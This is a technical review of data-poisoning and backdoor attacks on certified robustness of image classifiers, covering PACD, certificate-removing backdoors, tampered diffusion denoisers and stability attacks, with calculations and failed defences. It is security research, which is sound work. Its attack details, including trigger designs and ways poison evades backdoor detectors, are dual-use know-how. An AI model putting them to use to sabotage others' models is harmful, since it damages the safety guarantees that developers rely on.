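Mehra and colleagues also work through a two-dimensional example. The target class has mean (0.2, 0.2), the other class has mean (0.8, 0.8), and both have a standard deviation of 0.3 in every direction. The means are 0.6 × √2 ≈ 0.849 apart, so the boundary halfway between them is 0.424 from each.

The attacker shifts every target training point by 0.1 in each coordinate, away from the other class. This moves the target mean by 0.141 and the boundary by half as much, 0.071. The distance from the original target mean to the boundary falls to 0.354. (Mehra and colleagues print 0.3546, apparently a slip for 0.3536.)

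They calculate only these distances. The distance from the mean is not the ACR, because the ACR counts every misclassified point as zero instead of giving it a negative distance. For a Gaussian class whose mean lies a distance d on the correct side of the boundary, the ACR is

d · Φ(d/0.3) + 0.3 · φ(d/0.3),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Applying this formula to the example gives the ACR figures below, which, like the accuracies, are additional calculations and do not come from Mehra and colleagues.

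| | Clean training data | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from target mean to boundary | 0.424 | 0.354 |
| ACR, target class | 0.435 | 0.371 |
| ACR, other class | 0.435 | 0.501 |
| ACR, both classes | 0.435 | 0.436 |
| Accuracy, target class | 92.1% | 88.1% |
| Accuracy, other class | 92.1% | 95.1% |
| Accuracy, both classes | 92.1% | 91.6% |

The target class loses about 15% of its ACR. Part of this loss comes from new errors, but most comes from points the classifier still gets right, whose mean radius falls from 0.472 to 0.421.

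When the classes have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the boundary moves by the same amount and the target-class ACR falls by a sixth, from 0.424 to 0.354. Target-class accuracy stays above 99.9%, so nearly all of the loss comes from smaller radii at points that are still classified correctly. Good separation therefore protects the labels but not the radii. Suya and colleagues, who measured only errors, found that well-separated classes with little spread resist poisoning best. In their experiments, adding 3% poisoned points raised the error of a linear classifier by 2.7 percentage points on a well-separated pair of handwritten digits and by 31.9 points on a poorly separated collection of emails.

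### How the calculation compares with a trained classifier

Mehra and colleagues checked the example by running the bilevel attack on logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, using Gaussian augmentation. They report these results for the target class:

| Noise level σ | ACR, clean | ACR, poisoned | ACA, clean | ACA, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.405 | 0.359 | 90.0% | 88.0% |
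| 0.50 | 0.414 | 0.359 | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.412 | 0.354 | 90.0% | 87.6% |

They conclude that these results match the analytic solution. The proper comparison is with the calculated ACR, which falls by 15%, from 0.435 to 0.371, and not with the distance from the mean. The match is good but not exact. The measured ACR falls by 11% to 14%, and every measured value is slightly below the calculated one.

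Chance could explain much of the gap if the test class had only a few hundred points. Sampling also affects the gap slightly at σ = 0.25, because it keeps CERTIFY from returning a radius above about 0.95. That limit alone lowers the clean ACR by about 0.005 and the poisoned ACR by half as much, so the attack looks slightly weaker than it is.

The change of loss function matters little here because, for two Gaussian classes of equal size and spread, logistic regression also puts the boundary halfway between the means if it has enough data. Theorem 1 covers only one dimension, so it does not rule out a two-dimensional attacker doing better by tilting the boundary, but the numerical search gave no sign of this.

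### Why an average over classes can hide the loss

In the example, a developer who looks only at averages over both classes sees accuracy fall by about half a percentage point and ACR rise slightly. ACR rises because the boundary has moved away from the other class, whose radii grow. If the attacker moves the target points farther, by 0.3 in each coordinate, the target-class ACR falls to 0.254, but the ACR over both classes rises to 0.446.

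This follows from convexity and doesn't depend on the Gaussian shape. Let G(d) be the ACR of a class whose mean lies a distance d on the correct side of the boundary. It is the average of max(d + z, 0), where z is a point's offset from its class mean, measured at right angles to the boundary. As d grows, each of these terms stays at zero and then rises in a straight line. A curve of that shape is convex, and so is any average of such curves. If the boundary starts at a distance d from both means and moves by s toward the target class, convexity gives

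[G(d − s) + G(d + s)] / 2 ≥ G(d).

The left side is the new ACR over both classes and the right side is the old one, so ACR cannot fall. A target point can lose at most its original radius, while every correctly classified point of the other class gains the full s. The argument requires two equally common classes with the same symmetric spread, and a boundary that starts halfway between them and keeps its angle.

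Accuracy over both classes can fall, but it changes little at first. When the boundary starts halfway between two such classes, a small shift toward the target class causes errors on some target points but corrects errors on nearly as many points of the other class.

Pushing the boundary far past the target class would produce the single-class classifier that Sun and colleagues use to criticize ACR. They prove that its ACR can grow without limit as the number of noisy copies increases.

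Large differences between classes also occur without an attacker. When Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) raised σ from 0.12 to 0.50 on CIFAR-10 in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, the ACR over all classes rose from 0.28 to 0.51, but the smoothed classifier's accuracy on its worst class fell from 67.8% to 42.4%. In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.25. At radius 0.25, they certified 60% of CIFAR-10 test images, but only 32% in the worst class. A weak class alone is therefore not evidence of poisoning. To find the damage, a developer needs to compare the figures for each class with those of a clean model.

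### What does not carry over to deep networks

A deep network's decision boundary can bend, so poison could pull it closer to the target class in one region and leave it unchanged elsewhere. The other classes therefore don't necessarily gain what the target class loses. Mehra and colleagues report ACR only for the target class, so it is unknown whether the other classes gained in their experiments. Even if the other classes' radii stayed the same, a fall of 0.1 in the ACR of one of ten equally common classes would lower the overall ACR by only 0.01.

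Smoothing changes a curved boundary, unlike a flat one. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that a class region enclosed on all sides shrinks when σ is large enough. When they applied smoothing with σ = 0.5 to a network trained without noise, accuracy fell to zero on more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes. The smoothed boundary therefore can't be read directly from the boundary of the poisoned base classifier. The certified radius is also only a lower bound on the distance to the smoothed boundary, rather than the exact distance.

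Unlike a one-dimensional threshold, a network can also change which input features it relies on. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear model with one strong feature and many weak ones. Adversarial training on clean data ignores the weak features because a test-time attacker can easily reverse them. If a poisoner shifts every feature further toward its own label, the weak features appear strong enough during training that the model learns to rely on them. With 300 weak features a tenth as strong as the main one, a standard deviation of 0.25, and changes of up to 0.2 per feature, accuracy under attack falls from above 99% to below 1%. As in Theorem 1, the poison makes the training classes easier to separate, but here it does damage by changing the boundary's angle.

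The rule that only the mean of the poisoned points matters also has no known counterpart for deep networks, so the uniform shift and the exact trade in Corollary 2 may not hold for them. The basic mechanism seems to carry over, since Mehra and colleagues found that their poison also moved the smoothed boundary of deep networks closer to target-class test images.

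## What the experiments found

PACD shrank the certified radii of the target class under all three training methods that Mehra and colleagues attacked. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the average certified radius (ACR) of the "ship" class fell by 36% to 89%, depending on the training method. Part of that spread is probably due to how closely the attacker imitated the victim's training, rather than how well each method resists poisoning.

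### How Mehra and colleagues measured the damage

The main target classes were again "ship" in CIFAR-10 and the digit 8 in MNIST. The attacker altered every training image in the target class, by at most 0.03 per pixel value for ships and 0.1 for eights. Mehra and colleagues then trained five networks from scratch on the poisoned data and compared them with networks trained on clean data. They ran CERTIFY on 500 randomly chosen, unaltered test images of the target class.

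Five hundred images are enough to measure effects of this size. At σ = 0.25, CERTIFY returns radii between 0 and about 0.95, so their standard deviation is at most 0.48 and the standard error of their mean is at most about 0.02. The CIFAR-10 losses reported below are all at least ten times larger than this standard error. Differences between training runs add more uncertainty, especially after poisoning. In one set of MNIST runs, the ACR varied by about 0.02 between networks trained on clean data and by about 0.10 between networks trained on poisoned data.

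The networks were small: a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and a simple convolutional network for MNIST. Trained without noise, they reached 85% accuracy over all ten CIFAR-10 classes and 99.3% on MNIST. Except in the SmoothAdv experiments, the CIFAR-10 victims also randomly flipped and cropped their training images, a routine way to add variety to a dataset. The poisoned images therefore had to work even when mirrored or cropped.

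Mehra and colleagues also tried a watermarking baseline, which needs no optimization. It blends each target-class training image with a random image from another class at 10% opacity, then clips each pixel's change to the same cap as PACD. On MNIST the clipping has no effect, because a 10% blend can't change a pixel value by more than 0.1. On CIFAR-10 it limits the change wherever the two images differ by more than 0.3. PACD's poison lowered the radii more than the watermark did, so the damage doesn't come just from faint traces of other classes.

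### Certified radii before and after poisoning

The table gives the ACR of the CIFAR-10 "ship" class at σ = 0.25. In each row, the attacker made the poison for the training method the victim used.

| Training method | ACR, clean data | ACR, poisoned data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.521 | 0.059 | 89% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.504 | 0.271 | 46% |
| MACER | 0.593 | 0.379 | 36% |

Under Gaussian augmentation, the drop in radius from 0.521 to 0.059 removes almost all of the guarantee. A change of length 0.521, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, moves each value by about 2.4 of the 256 brightness levels, while a change of length 0.059 moves each by about a quarter of a level. For a single image, a radius of 0.521 requires the base classifier to label about 98% of noisy copies correctly, while a radius of 0.059 requires only 59%. Part of each drop in the table may come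 from new mistakes by the smoothed classifier.

The attack worked on MNIST but did less damage. With Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.5, the ACR of the digit 8 fell by about half, from 1.48 to 0.73, even though the cap on MNIST is more than three times as high. The experiments on the two datasets differ in too many ways, including the noise level, to say why the damage was smaller.

Because ships and eights could have been unusually easy targets, Mehra and colleagues made a separate poisoned set for each of the ten classes in both datasets. They trained five networks on each set with Gaussian augmentation, and the average certified radius (ACR) fell for all 20 classes.

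### Real attacks on the poisoned classifier

Because a certified radius is only a lower bound, poison could shrink the radii without making the classifier easier to fool. Mehra and colleagues tested this by attacking the smoothed classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD). This method takes repeated small steps toward a wrong label and pulls the image back whenever it moves beyond a set l2 distance from the original. They ran 100 steps at each of a range of distances between 0.01 and 10, and recorded the smallest distance at which the attack on each image succeeded.

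For ships at σ = 0.25 under Gaussian augmentation, the mean distance fell from 1.754 to 0.132, so an attacker of the poisoned model needs, on average, a change about a thirteenth as large.

Together with the certified radii, these figures show that the poisoned model is easier to fool, and that its smaller radii are not just a product of looser bounds. The size of a successful attack is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest label change, and the certified radius is a lower bound. The average distance is between 0.521 and 1.754 for the clean model and at most 0.132 for the poisoned one, well below the clean model's lower bound.

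The distances for individual images are rough, because the attack used only 10 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image to approximate the smoothed classifier's vote. Some of the drop may also come from ship images that the poisoned classifier already gets wrong, which need no attack. If the model were still as robust as before, neither problem could plausibly explain a thirteenfold drop.

### Why Gaussian augmentation lost the most

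The experiments don't show that MACER resists poison best, despite its results in the table, because the attacker imitated some victims much better than others.

With Gaussian augmentation, the attacker's setup closely matched the victim's, with the same loss and one noisy copy of each training image. With MACER, the attacker used fewer noisy copies than the victim and prepared for a much weaker radius penalty. The attacker set the penalty's weight λ to 1, while the CIFAR-10 victim set it to 12 at σ = 0.25.

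For SmoothAdv, the attacker could only approximate the victim's training. The victim was also weak, with a clean ACR of 0.504, slightly below the 0.521 for Gaussian augmentation, whereas Zhai and colleagues found SmoothAdv well ahead over all ten classes. The light version of SmoothAdv and the lack of flips and crops probably both lowered the ACR, although a single class may not follow the overall pattern.

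MACER and SmoothAdv may still offer some protection, because both directly train the smoothed classifier to keep its label stable, and a poisoner has to overcome that training. Measuring the protection would require giving the attacker the victim's exact settings and the same amount of computation for each of the three methods. Until then, the 36% loss under MACER is better read as the damage done by an attacker at a disadvantage than as the most that poisoning can do.

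### Victims the attacker did not plan for

Poisoned data made for one training method also shrank the certified radii of models trained with another of the three. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know exactly which method the victim will use, so keeping it secret offers little protection.

The poison also worked on deeper networks. Mehra and colleagues made it with ResNet-20 and tested it on ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, which follow the same design with more layers. They trained three networks of each depth with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.5, and the ACR of the "ship" class fell for both deeper designs. An attacker can therefore run the compute-heavy bilevel optimization on a small network even when the victim trains a larger one.

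These tests cover a narrow range of victim models. ResNets of different depths process images similarly, so a pattern that misleads one is likely to mislead another. The results are weaker evidence about networks with other architectures.

### Weight regularization and its cost

Weight regularization adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss. It had weakened earlier poisoning attacks, so Mehra and colleagues tested it against PACD. The table gives the ACR of the MNIST digit 8 at σ = 0.5, averaged over three networks, for four strengths of the penalty.

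| Training noise | Training data | No penalty | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| None | Poisoned | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gaussian augmentation | Clean | 1.48 | 1.49 | 1.29 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian augmentation | Poisoned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

For networks trained without noise, the strongest penalty rescues most of the radius. The poisoned ACR rises from 0.01 to 0.68, while the clean ACR falls only from 0.95 to 0.82. The developer pays for this in accuracy, which drops from 99% to 92% on clean eights. (Mehra and colleagues don't specify whether these are accuracies of the base or the smoothed classifier.)

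With Gaussian augmentation, the same penalty at its strongest lowers the clean ACR by 43% without improving the poisoned ACR, which is 0.72 with the penalty and 0.73 without it. The relative loss from poisoning shrinks from 51% to 15%, but only because the clean model gets worse. The intermediate strengths do no better, with poisoned ACRs of 0.62 and 0.58. Some of these differences are within the variation between runs, but none suggests a useful setting.

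Even on poisoned data, the unregularized network trained with noise has an average certified radius (ACR) at least as high as that of the best network trained without noise. A developer who wants large radii would therefore do better to train with noise and leave out the heavy regularization penalty.

### Larger changes and fewer images

Raising the cap on pixel changes strengthens the attack, because the attacker can make larger changes as well as all the smaller ones. It also makes the changes easier to see. An attacker who can alter only a few images might accept more visible changes for a stronger attack, and Mehra and colleagues tested this case in one small experiment.

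In one experiment, the researchers picked five CIFAR-10 test images of birds at random and tried to shrink the certified radius of each one separately. For each target, they altered the 500 closest training birds, which make up 1% of the dataset and about a ninth of the bird class. They doubled the cap on the alterations, from 0.03 to 0.06. Averaged over three networks trained with Gaussian augmentation, the mean certified radius of the five targets fell from 0.63 to 0.26.

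That is a loss of 59% from altering 1% of the data, more than the linear case would suggest. In the linear case, altering a ninth of a class by 0.06 is equivalent to altering the whole class by less than 0.007, under a quarter of the cap used on ships. In a deep network, though, poison placed near one image may pull the boundary closer only around that image.

Five images from one class are far too few to estimate how often this works. Mehra and colleagues report only the average, so one or two badly affected bird images could account for much of the drop. The attacker also has to know the target image in advance and be able to alter the training images nearest to it. The test does show that an attacker can sometimes do serious damage without controlling a whole class.

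The class-wide attack might not survive a similar cut in the number of altered images. Tao and colleagues varied the share of altered images in their own attack, which slightly changes the training images of every class so that adversarial training produces a less robust network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a PGD attack was 50.6% after training on clean data and 37.6% when they had altered every image. Accuracy rose to 41.5% when they left 10% of the images clean, 47.0% with 40% clean, and 50.6% with 80% clean. This was a different attack on a different kind of training, but it suggests that a modest share of clean images could weaken poison aimed at a whole class.

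### Replications and later attacks

Searches of the literature up to late 2026 found no independent replication of PACD, no attempt to run it on ImageNet and no stronger direct successor, so the evidence on its effects comes from one research group and two datasets of small images. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), the newest closely related work, develops a defence.

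The most similar later attacks on certificates use backdoors. Lorenz and colleagues added images with a small white square in one corner and random labels to the training set. Because the labels follow no pattern, the network can't learn a confident answer for images with the square, and the certifier fails on them. Their largest drop in certified predictions, 95 percentage points, required an attacker who controls the training run. With poisoned data alone, the largest drop was about 85 points, on MNIST, where poisoning 1% of the training data cut the share of certified predictions on images with the square from 88.3% to 3.5%.

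Images without the square lost at most 8 points across MNIST and a German traffic sign dataset. The attacker needs far fewer poisoned images than with PACD, but has to use wrong labels and place the square on each input at test time. Lorenz and colleagues expect that similar backdoors could work against randomized smoothing, but did not test this.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, attacked smoothing through the denoiser. Their attacker publishes a diffusion model with a hidden backdoor, and the victim downloads it and places it in front of a classifier. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor alone lowered the share of images certified at radius 0.5 from 61.4% to 59.8%, and adding the trigger to the images lowered it to 8.7%. The attack tampers with the model rather than poisoning its training data, but it exposes a weak point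 in the pipelines that PACD's experiments don't cover.

Any image certified at radius 1.0 is also certified at radius 0.5, so the certified share can't be higher at 1.0 for the same images and the same smoothed classifier. Yet they report that 17.4% of triggered images were certified at radius 1.0, twice the share at 0.5, and suggest that larger perturbations disrupt the trigger.

Li and colleagues also found that poison may not transfer equally well to every kind of network. When they used the tampered denoiser to clean up inputs for an ordinary classifier, triggered images fooled three convolutional networks 78% to 79% of the time, but fooled a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, only 35% of the time.

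*Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes two clean-label poisoning attacks on adversarial training but does not measure certified radii. One alters a small fraction of the training images to control how the model classifies a single test image. The other puts a small visible sticker on every training image to lower accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs.

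Like PACD, the attack by Tao and colleagues aims to make the finished model less robust, but it needs much less compute because it doesn't solve a bilevel problem. The attacker trains one slightly robust network, then adjusts each training image to make it easier for this network to classify. Changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value, about the same as PACD's cap on CIFAR-10, lowered accuracy under a strong set of attacks from 47.0% to 35.4%. Poison made with one ResNet also lowered accuracy under a PGD attack by 12 to 14 points on five other convolutional designs.

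Because this method needs less computation, the experiments could extend beyond CIFAR-10 to Tiny-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and fewer classes. Poisoning cut accuracy under attack on Tiny-ImageNet by about a third, from 18.5% to 12.5%. Poison that weakens robustness can therefore work on more varied images than those in PACD's tests, at least when the attacker alters the whole training set and the victim uses adversarial training.

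## Does clean accuracy stay intact?

PACD lowers accuracy on the class it targets. For CIFAR-10 ships at σ = 0.25, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate fell from 86% to 27%. Mehra and colleagues acknowledge that certified accuracy falls along with the radii, but readers can easily get the opposite impression because the paper contrasts PACD with earlier poisoning attacks that lower accuracy on chosen images. Some other attacks on robustness leave accuracy intact, and one raises it.

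### Four kinds of clean accuracy

Clean accuracy can refer to the base classifier or the smoothed classifier, and it can be measured on the target class or on all classes. A base classifier can label an unaltered image of a ship correctly but misclassify most noisy copies of that image, so the smoothed classifier's accuracy can fall sharply while the base classifier's stays high.

For networks trained on PACD's poison, Mehra and colleagues report only one of the four:

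| | Target class | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| Base classifier | Not reported | Not reported |
| Smoothed classifier | Falls (measured as ACA) | Not reported |

ACA, the share of images labeled correctly with a radius above zero, fell for the target class in all 15 tested combinations of dataset, training method and noise level. The drops ranged from 5 to 59 percentage points.

ACA somewhat understates the smoothed classifier's accuracy, because it counts an abstention as an error even when the correct label has the most votes. Mehra and colleagues don't report how many of the ship images that stopped counting as correct received a wrong label and how many led to an abstention.

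The base-classifier accuracies in the comparison of training methods come from networks trained on ordinary poison, so they are not evidence that PACD preserves the base classifier's accuracy. Running the PACD-poisoned networks once on the test set would show whether it does.

### How much of the loss comes from smaller radii

ACR equals ACA multiplied by the mean radius among the certified images. The table shows these two factors separately for networks trained with Gaussian augmentation, using the digit 8 at σ = 0.5 and ships at σ = 0.25.

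| | Digit 8, clean data | Digit 8, poisoned data | Ship, clean data | Ship, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR | 1.481 | 0.733 | 0.521 | 0.059 |
| ACA | 99.16% | 90.68% | 85.76% | 26.84% |
| Mean radius of certified images | 1.49 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

If the images that the smoothed classifier no longer classifies correctly had average radii under the clean model, then for the digit 8 they account for 0.0848 × 1.49 = 0.127 of the 0.748 drop in ACR, or 17%. The other 83% comes from smaller radii on images that the classifier still gets right. Under the same assumption, lost images account for 77% of the drop for ships, and smaller radii for 23%.

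These shares are estimates, because the images that dropped out probably already had smaller radii than average. Sampling limits how large a certified radius can be, which gives firmer bounds. At σ = 0.25 no radius can exceed about 0.95, so the 27% of ships that kept a certificate contributed at most 0.256 to the clean ACR of 0.521. The ships that lost their certificates contributed the other 0.265 or more, which is at least 57% of the drop. For the digit 8, the same reasoning shows that lost images account for at most 24% of the drop.

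It is roughly true on MNIST at this noise level that PACD shrinks the radii and leaves most labels intact, but this is badly wrong for CIFAR-10. Even on MNIST the damage to accuracy is not trivial, since the share of eights without a correct certified label rose elevenfold, from 0.84% to 9.32%.

### Accuracy over all ten classes

Each class makes up about a tenth of the test set, so if the other nine classes kept their accuracy, ACA over all classes would fall by about 0.85 points on MNIST and 5.9 points on CIFAR-10. Mehra and colleagues do not report ACA overall or for the other nine classes, so readers cannot check this assumption from their results. The true drop could be smaller, because a classifier that returns "ship" less often will mistake fewer other images for ships, or larger, if the poison lowers accuracy on neighbouring classes.

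A developer with a clean model for comparison would probably notice a drop of 5.9 points. When Sun and colleagues trained three networks with the same method on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the standard deviation of ACA over all classes was only 0.11 points.

Without a clean model for comparison, the drop would look unremarkable. Sun and colleagues reported an ACA of 81.3% with Gaussian augmentation and 73.4% with SmoothAdv, a wider gap than PACD would cause, without any attack. The drop would be much easier to notice in a class-by-class breakdown, since an ACA of 27% on ships stands out even among weak classes.

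### Does the weakness of ACR undermine the result?

Sun and colleagues argue that ACR rewards methods for neglecting difficult images. They trained a network with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 1 and, partway through, discarded the training images on which it performed badly, about 42% of the set. Discarding them raised ACR from 0.534 to 0.665 but lowered ACA from 51.5% to 46.8%. Adding two further changes that favour easy images brought ACR to 0.844 and ACA down to 42.0%.

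They also surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Seven claimed the best results so far based on average certified radius (ACR), even though their certified accuracy did not improve at some radii.

PACD's results don't have this problem, because ACR and ACA both fell. But the criticism that ACR is very sensitive to small changes on easy images does apply. The base classifier correctly labels about 99.9% of the noisy copies of an eight at the clean mean radius of 1.49, and about 94.7% of the copies of an eight at the poisoned mean of 0.81. A drop of about five percentage points cuts the radius by nearly half. The smaller radius is a real loss for anyone who relies on the guarantee, but the base classifier's behaviour on noisy images has changed much less than the ACR has.

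Sun and colleagues recommend replacing ACR with either certified accuracy at a range of radii or the whole distribution of pA, the share of noisy copies that receive the leading label. With this distribution, a developer can work out the certified accuracy for any number of noisy copies without running the network again. If more of one model's images than another's reach each level of pA from one half upward, the first model is better for any number of noisy copies.

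Mehra and colleagues report neither, but their averages limit what the certified accuracy could have been. After poisoning, at most 12% of ships can have had a radius of 0.5 or more, because a larger share would push the ACR above 0.059. On clean data, the share must have been at least 20%, because with a lower share the ACR could not reach 0.521 even if those ships had the maximum radius and every other certified ship had a radius just under 0.5. Poisoning would therefore also have lowered certified accuracy on ships at radius 0.5.

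### A backdoor that removes certificates and keeps the labels

Using a backdoor, Lorenz and colleagues showed that a network can stay accurate even when almost none of its predictions can be certified. The bound-based certifiers they used take all images whose pixel values lie within ε of the original and calculate, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on the network's outputs. The bounds at the last layer give each class a range of possible scores, and the certifiers certify the prediction if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

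The attack therefore only has to make these ranges overlap. In what Lorenz and colleagues call the direct attack, the attacker trains the network and supplies it to the victim, for example as a contractor would. The attacker combines three training goals:

- label ordinary images correctly
- keep the score ranges of ordinary images well apart, so that they can be certified
- make the ranges overlap on images with the trigger, a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the corner

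The loss for the third goal drops to zero as soon as one wrong class's range overlaps the right class's range. After that, the loss gives the network no further push to change the label. In practice, though, the network mislabeled many triggered images too, and accuracy on triggered MNIST images averaged only 46.9%.

Lorenz and colleagues then added a fourth goal, to label triggered images correctly, and obtained these results on MNIST:

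| Test images | Accuracy | Certified at ε = 0.01 | Certified at ε = 0.03 | Certified at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 98.7% | 98.1% | 95.7% | 94.1% |
| With the trigger | 98.6% | 95.7% | 7.8% | 0.0% |

Here the network classifies triggered images as accurately as ordinary ones, but at ε = 0.05 the certifier cannot certify any triggered image. At ε = 0.01 nearly all the certificates still hold, probably because a network that labels an image confidently also keeps that label when the image changes very slightly.

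This is the clearest demonstration that an attack can destroy certificates without affecting accuracy. PACD's attacker could not carry it out because they control neither the training run nor the victim's inputs.

### Random-label poisoning does not spare accuracy

Lorenz and colleagues' random-label poisoning, which needs no control over the training run, is hard to detect from accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy on MNIST images without the square stayed between 98.4% and 98.8%, depending on the training method, and the traffic-sign networks lost about one percentage point.

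On triggered images, accuracy fell from about 98% to 29% after ordinary training and to 31% after adversarial training. On traffic signs, with a training method designed to produce large certified regions, accuracy fell from 90% to 29%, and the share of images certified at ε = 0.01 fell from 73% to 32%.

A poison rate of 0.5%, half the usual 1%, lowered the certified share on triggered MNIST images to 8.9% at ε = 0.02. The evidence is more limited for larger networks because the certifier works poorly on them. For a traffic-sign network with six convolutional layers, it could not certify any prediction at ε = 0.01, with or without an attack. At ε = 0.003, the poisoned network's certified share was 50% on ordinary images and 32% on triggered ones.

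Lorenz and colleagues consider the lost accuracy unimportant because a victim who doesn't know the trigger can't test for it. That is a good argument about detection, but random-label poisoning still isn't an example of an attack that removes certificates while keeping the labels correct. If the victim runs the network without a certifier, most triggered images get a wrong label.

### Certified and wrong

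In one case, the random-label attack left most certificates in place but made most predictions wrong, which is arguably worse than removing the certificates. With the certification-oriented training method at ε = 0.05, 93.6% of triggered MNIST images were still certified, almost as many as without an attack. But accuracy on triggered images, averaged over the five values of ε, was 8.8%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

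Most of those certified labels must therefore have been wrong. Lorenz and colleagues count a prediction as certified if no small change can alter it, whether or not it is correct, so their certified share can exceed accuracy. ACA counts only correct labels, so it can't exceed accuracy.

They suspect that this training method puts so much weight on wide gaps between the score ranges that, without meaningful labels, the network settles on an arbitrary label and predicts it confidently. An online system would accept these predictions and never use its fallback. The attack was meant to make the model unavailable, but it instead produced confident errors that passed certification.

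### What abstaining costs

Lorenz and colleagues describe the cost of relying on a fallback with two formulas, in which a is the share of inputs on which the model abstains. If the fallback is less accurate than the model, the quality of the whole system is

(1 − a) · (quality of the model) + a · (quality of the fallback).

If the fallback is accurate but expensive, the average cost per input is

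(cost of the model) + a · (cost of the fallback).

The model's cost appears in full because the system always runs the model first.

Suppose that a person checks each image on which the model abstains, and that this takes 1,000 times as long as running the model, in line with Lorenz and colleagues' estimate of about three orders of magnitude. With the network from the direct attack at ε = 0.05, the model abstains on 5.9% of ordinary images, so the average time per image is 60 times that of running the model alone. If the attacker puts the trigger on a tenth of the inputs, the average rises to about 154 times, and if every input carries the trigger, it reaches 1,001 times.

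Lorenz and colleagues give the example of stickers on traffic signs that force drivers to take over from a self-driving car. Another is code that sends so many apps to an app store's human reviewers that releases stall. PACD could burden a fallback without any trigger, because it affects every genuine image of the target class, but the attacker couldn't choose when the extra work arrives.

### Three defences that failed

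Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences against backdoors, and none of them solved the problem.

Fine-pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, since these may serve the backdoor, and then briefly retrains the network on clean data. With 75% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer removed, accuracy on triggered images rose from 29.3% to 63.6% and the certified share from 15.6% to 38.0%. Both remained far below the 97.8% and 90.8% for clean images.

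Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that turns every image into the same class, and flags the model if one class is unusually easy to reach. It found nothing because the backdoor doesn't favour any class. Trojan network detection failed for a similar reason. It constructs inputs that strongly activate the network and checks whether some class scores jump, but the scores of all classes changed by similar amounts.

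These defences were built to find backdoors that cause a particular error. They are even less suited to PACD, which has no trigger.

Lorenz and colleagues conjecture that a similar backdoor would work against randomized smoothing. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it. If the network learns to give unstable labels to images with the square, the votes on noisy copies should split and the radius should shrink. Noise at σ = 0.25 would hardly hide a solid white square on the black background of an MNIST image, since averaging over the square's 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter of that level.

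### Backdoors in the denoiser

The closest test on smoothing is Li and colleagues' tampered diffusion model. Their trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole image and optimized to fool a stand-in classifier. An untampered denoiser removes most of the pattern's effect, so the attacker trains the denoiser to pass the pattern through to the classifier while treating ordinary images normally.

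The small drop in certified accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images may be due to chance, because Li and colleagues tested only 500 images, which gives each percentage a standard error of about two percentage points. The drop on triggered images was far too large to be due to chance. The attack also worked on CIFAR-100, where the share of triggered images certified at radius 0.5 fell from 27.4% with the original denoiser to 2.4% with the tampered one.

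The denoiser attack doesn't preserve accuracy on triggered images either. Li and colleagues measured the ordinary accuracy of an uncertified classifier on images cleaned by the denoiser. On images without the trigger, accuracy was 89.2% with the original denoiser and 89.0% with the tampered one. On triggered images, the error rate rose from 11.6% to 81.7%. Wrong labels therefore probably explain much of the fall in certified accuracy. For the smoothed classifier, they report certified accuracy only at radii 0.5 and 1.0, so the results don't show how much of the loss comes from misclassified images and how much from smaller radii.

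Li and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that only poisons data, in which the victim fine-tunes a clean diffusion model on images that include some with the trigger. With 0.3% of the images poisoned, 41.5% of triggered test images were misclassified, and with 1% poisoned, 74.9% were. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed near 89% in both cases. A denoiser learns from images without labels, so a reviewer of the training data would have no wrong labels to find. They didn't measure certified accuracy for this version.

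### Poison that raises accuracy

Tao and colleagues' attack on adversarial training, which they call a stability attack, makes the model less robust but more accurate on unaltered images. The table gives accuracy over all classes, first on unaltered test images and then under AutoAttack, a strong combination of test-time attacks. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Accuracy, clean training data | Accuracy, poisoned training data | Under attack, clean training data | Under attack, poisoned training data |
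|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 88.1% | 47.0% | 35.4% |
| SVHN | 94.0% | 96.1% | 50.5% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 24.3% | 18.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.3% | 55.9% | 18.5% | 12.5% |

Clean accuracy rises because the poison makes the network rely on weak features, which are still informative on unaltered test images but cause errors under attack.

A developer who watches accuracy would see this as an improvement. Testing robustness on held-out images from the same poisoned source may not reveal the problem either. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) derives a limit on how much higher a model's loss under attack can be on new data than on its training data. The limit depends on the data distribution, and the paper uses it to explain why this gap shrinks under stability attacks. Poisoned images are easier to classify robustly,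 so new images with the same poison look easy too. The developer needs test images from a source that the attacker could not reach.

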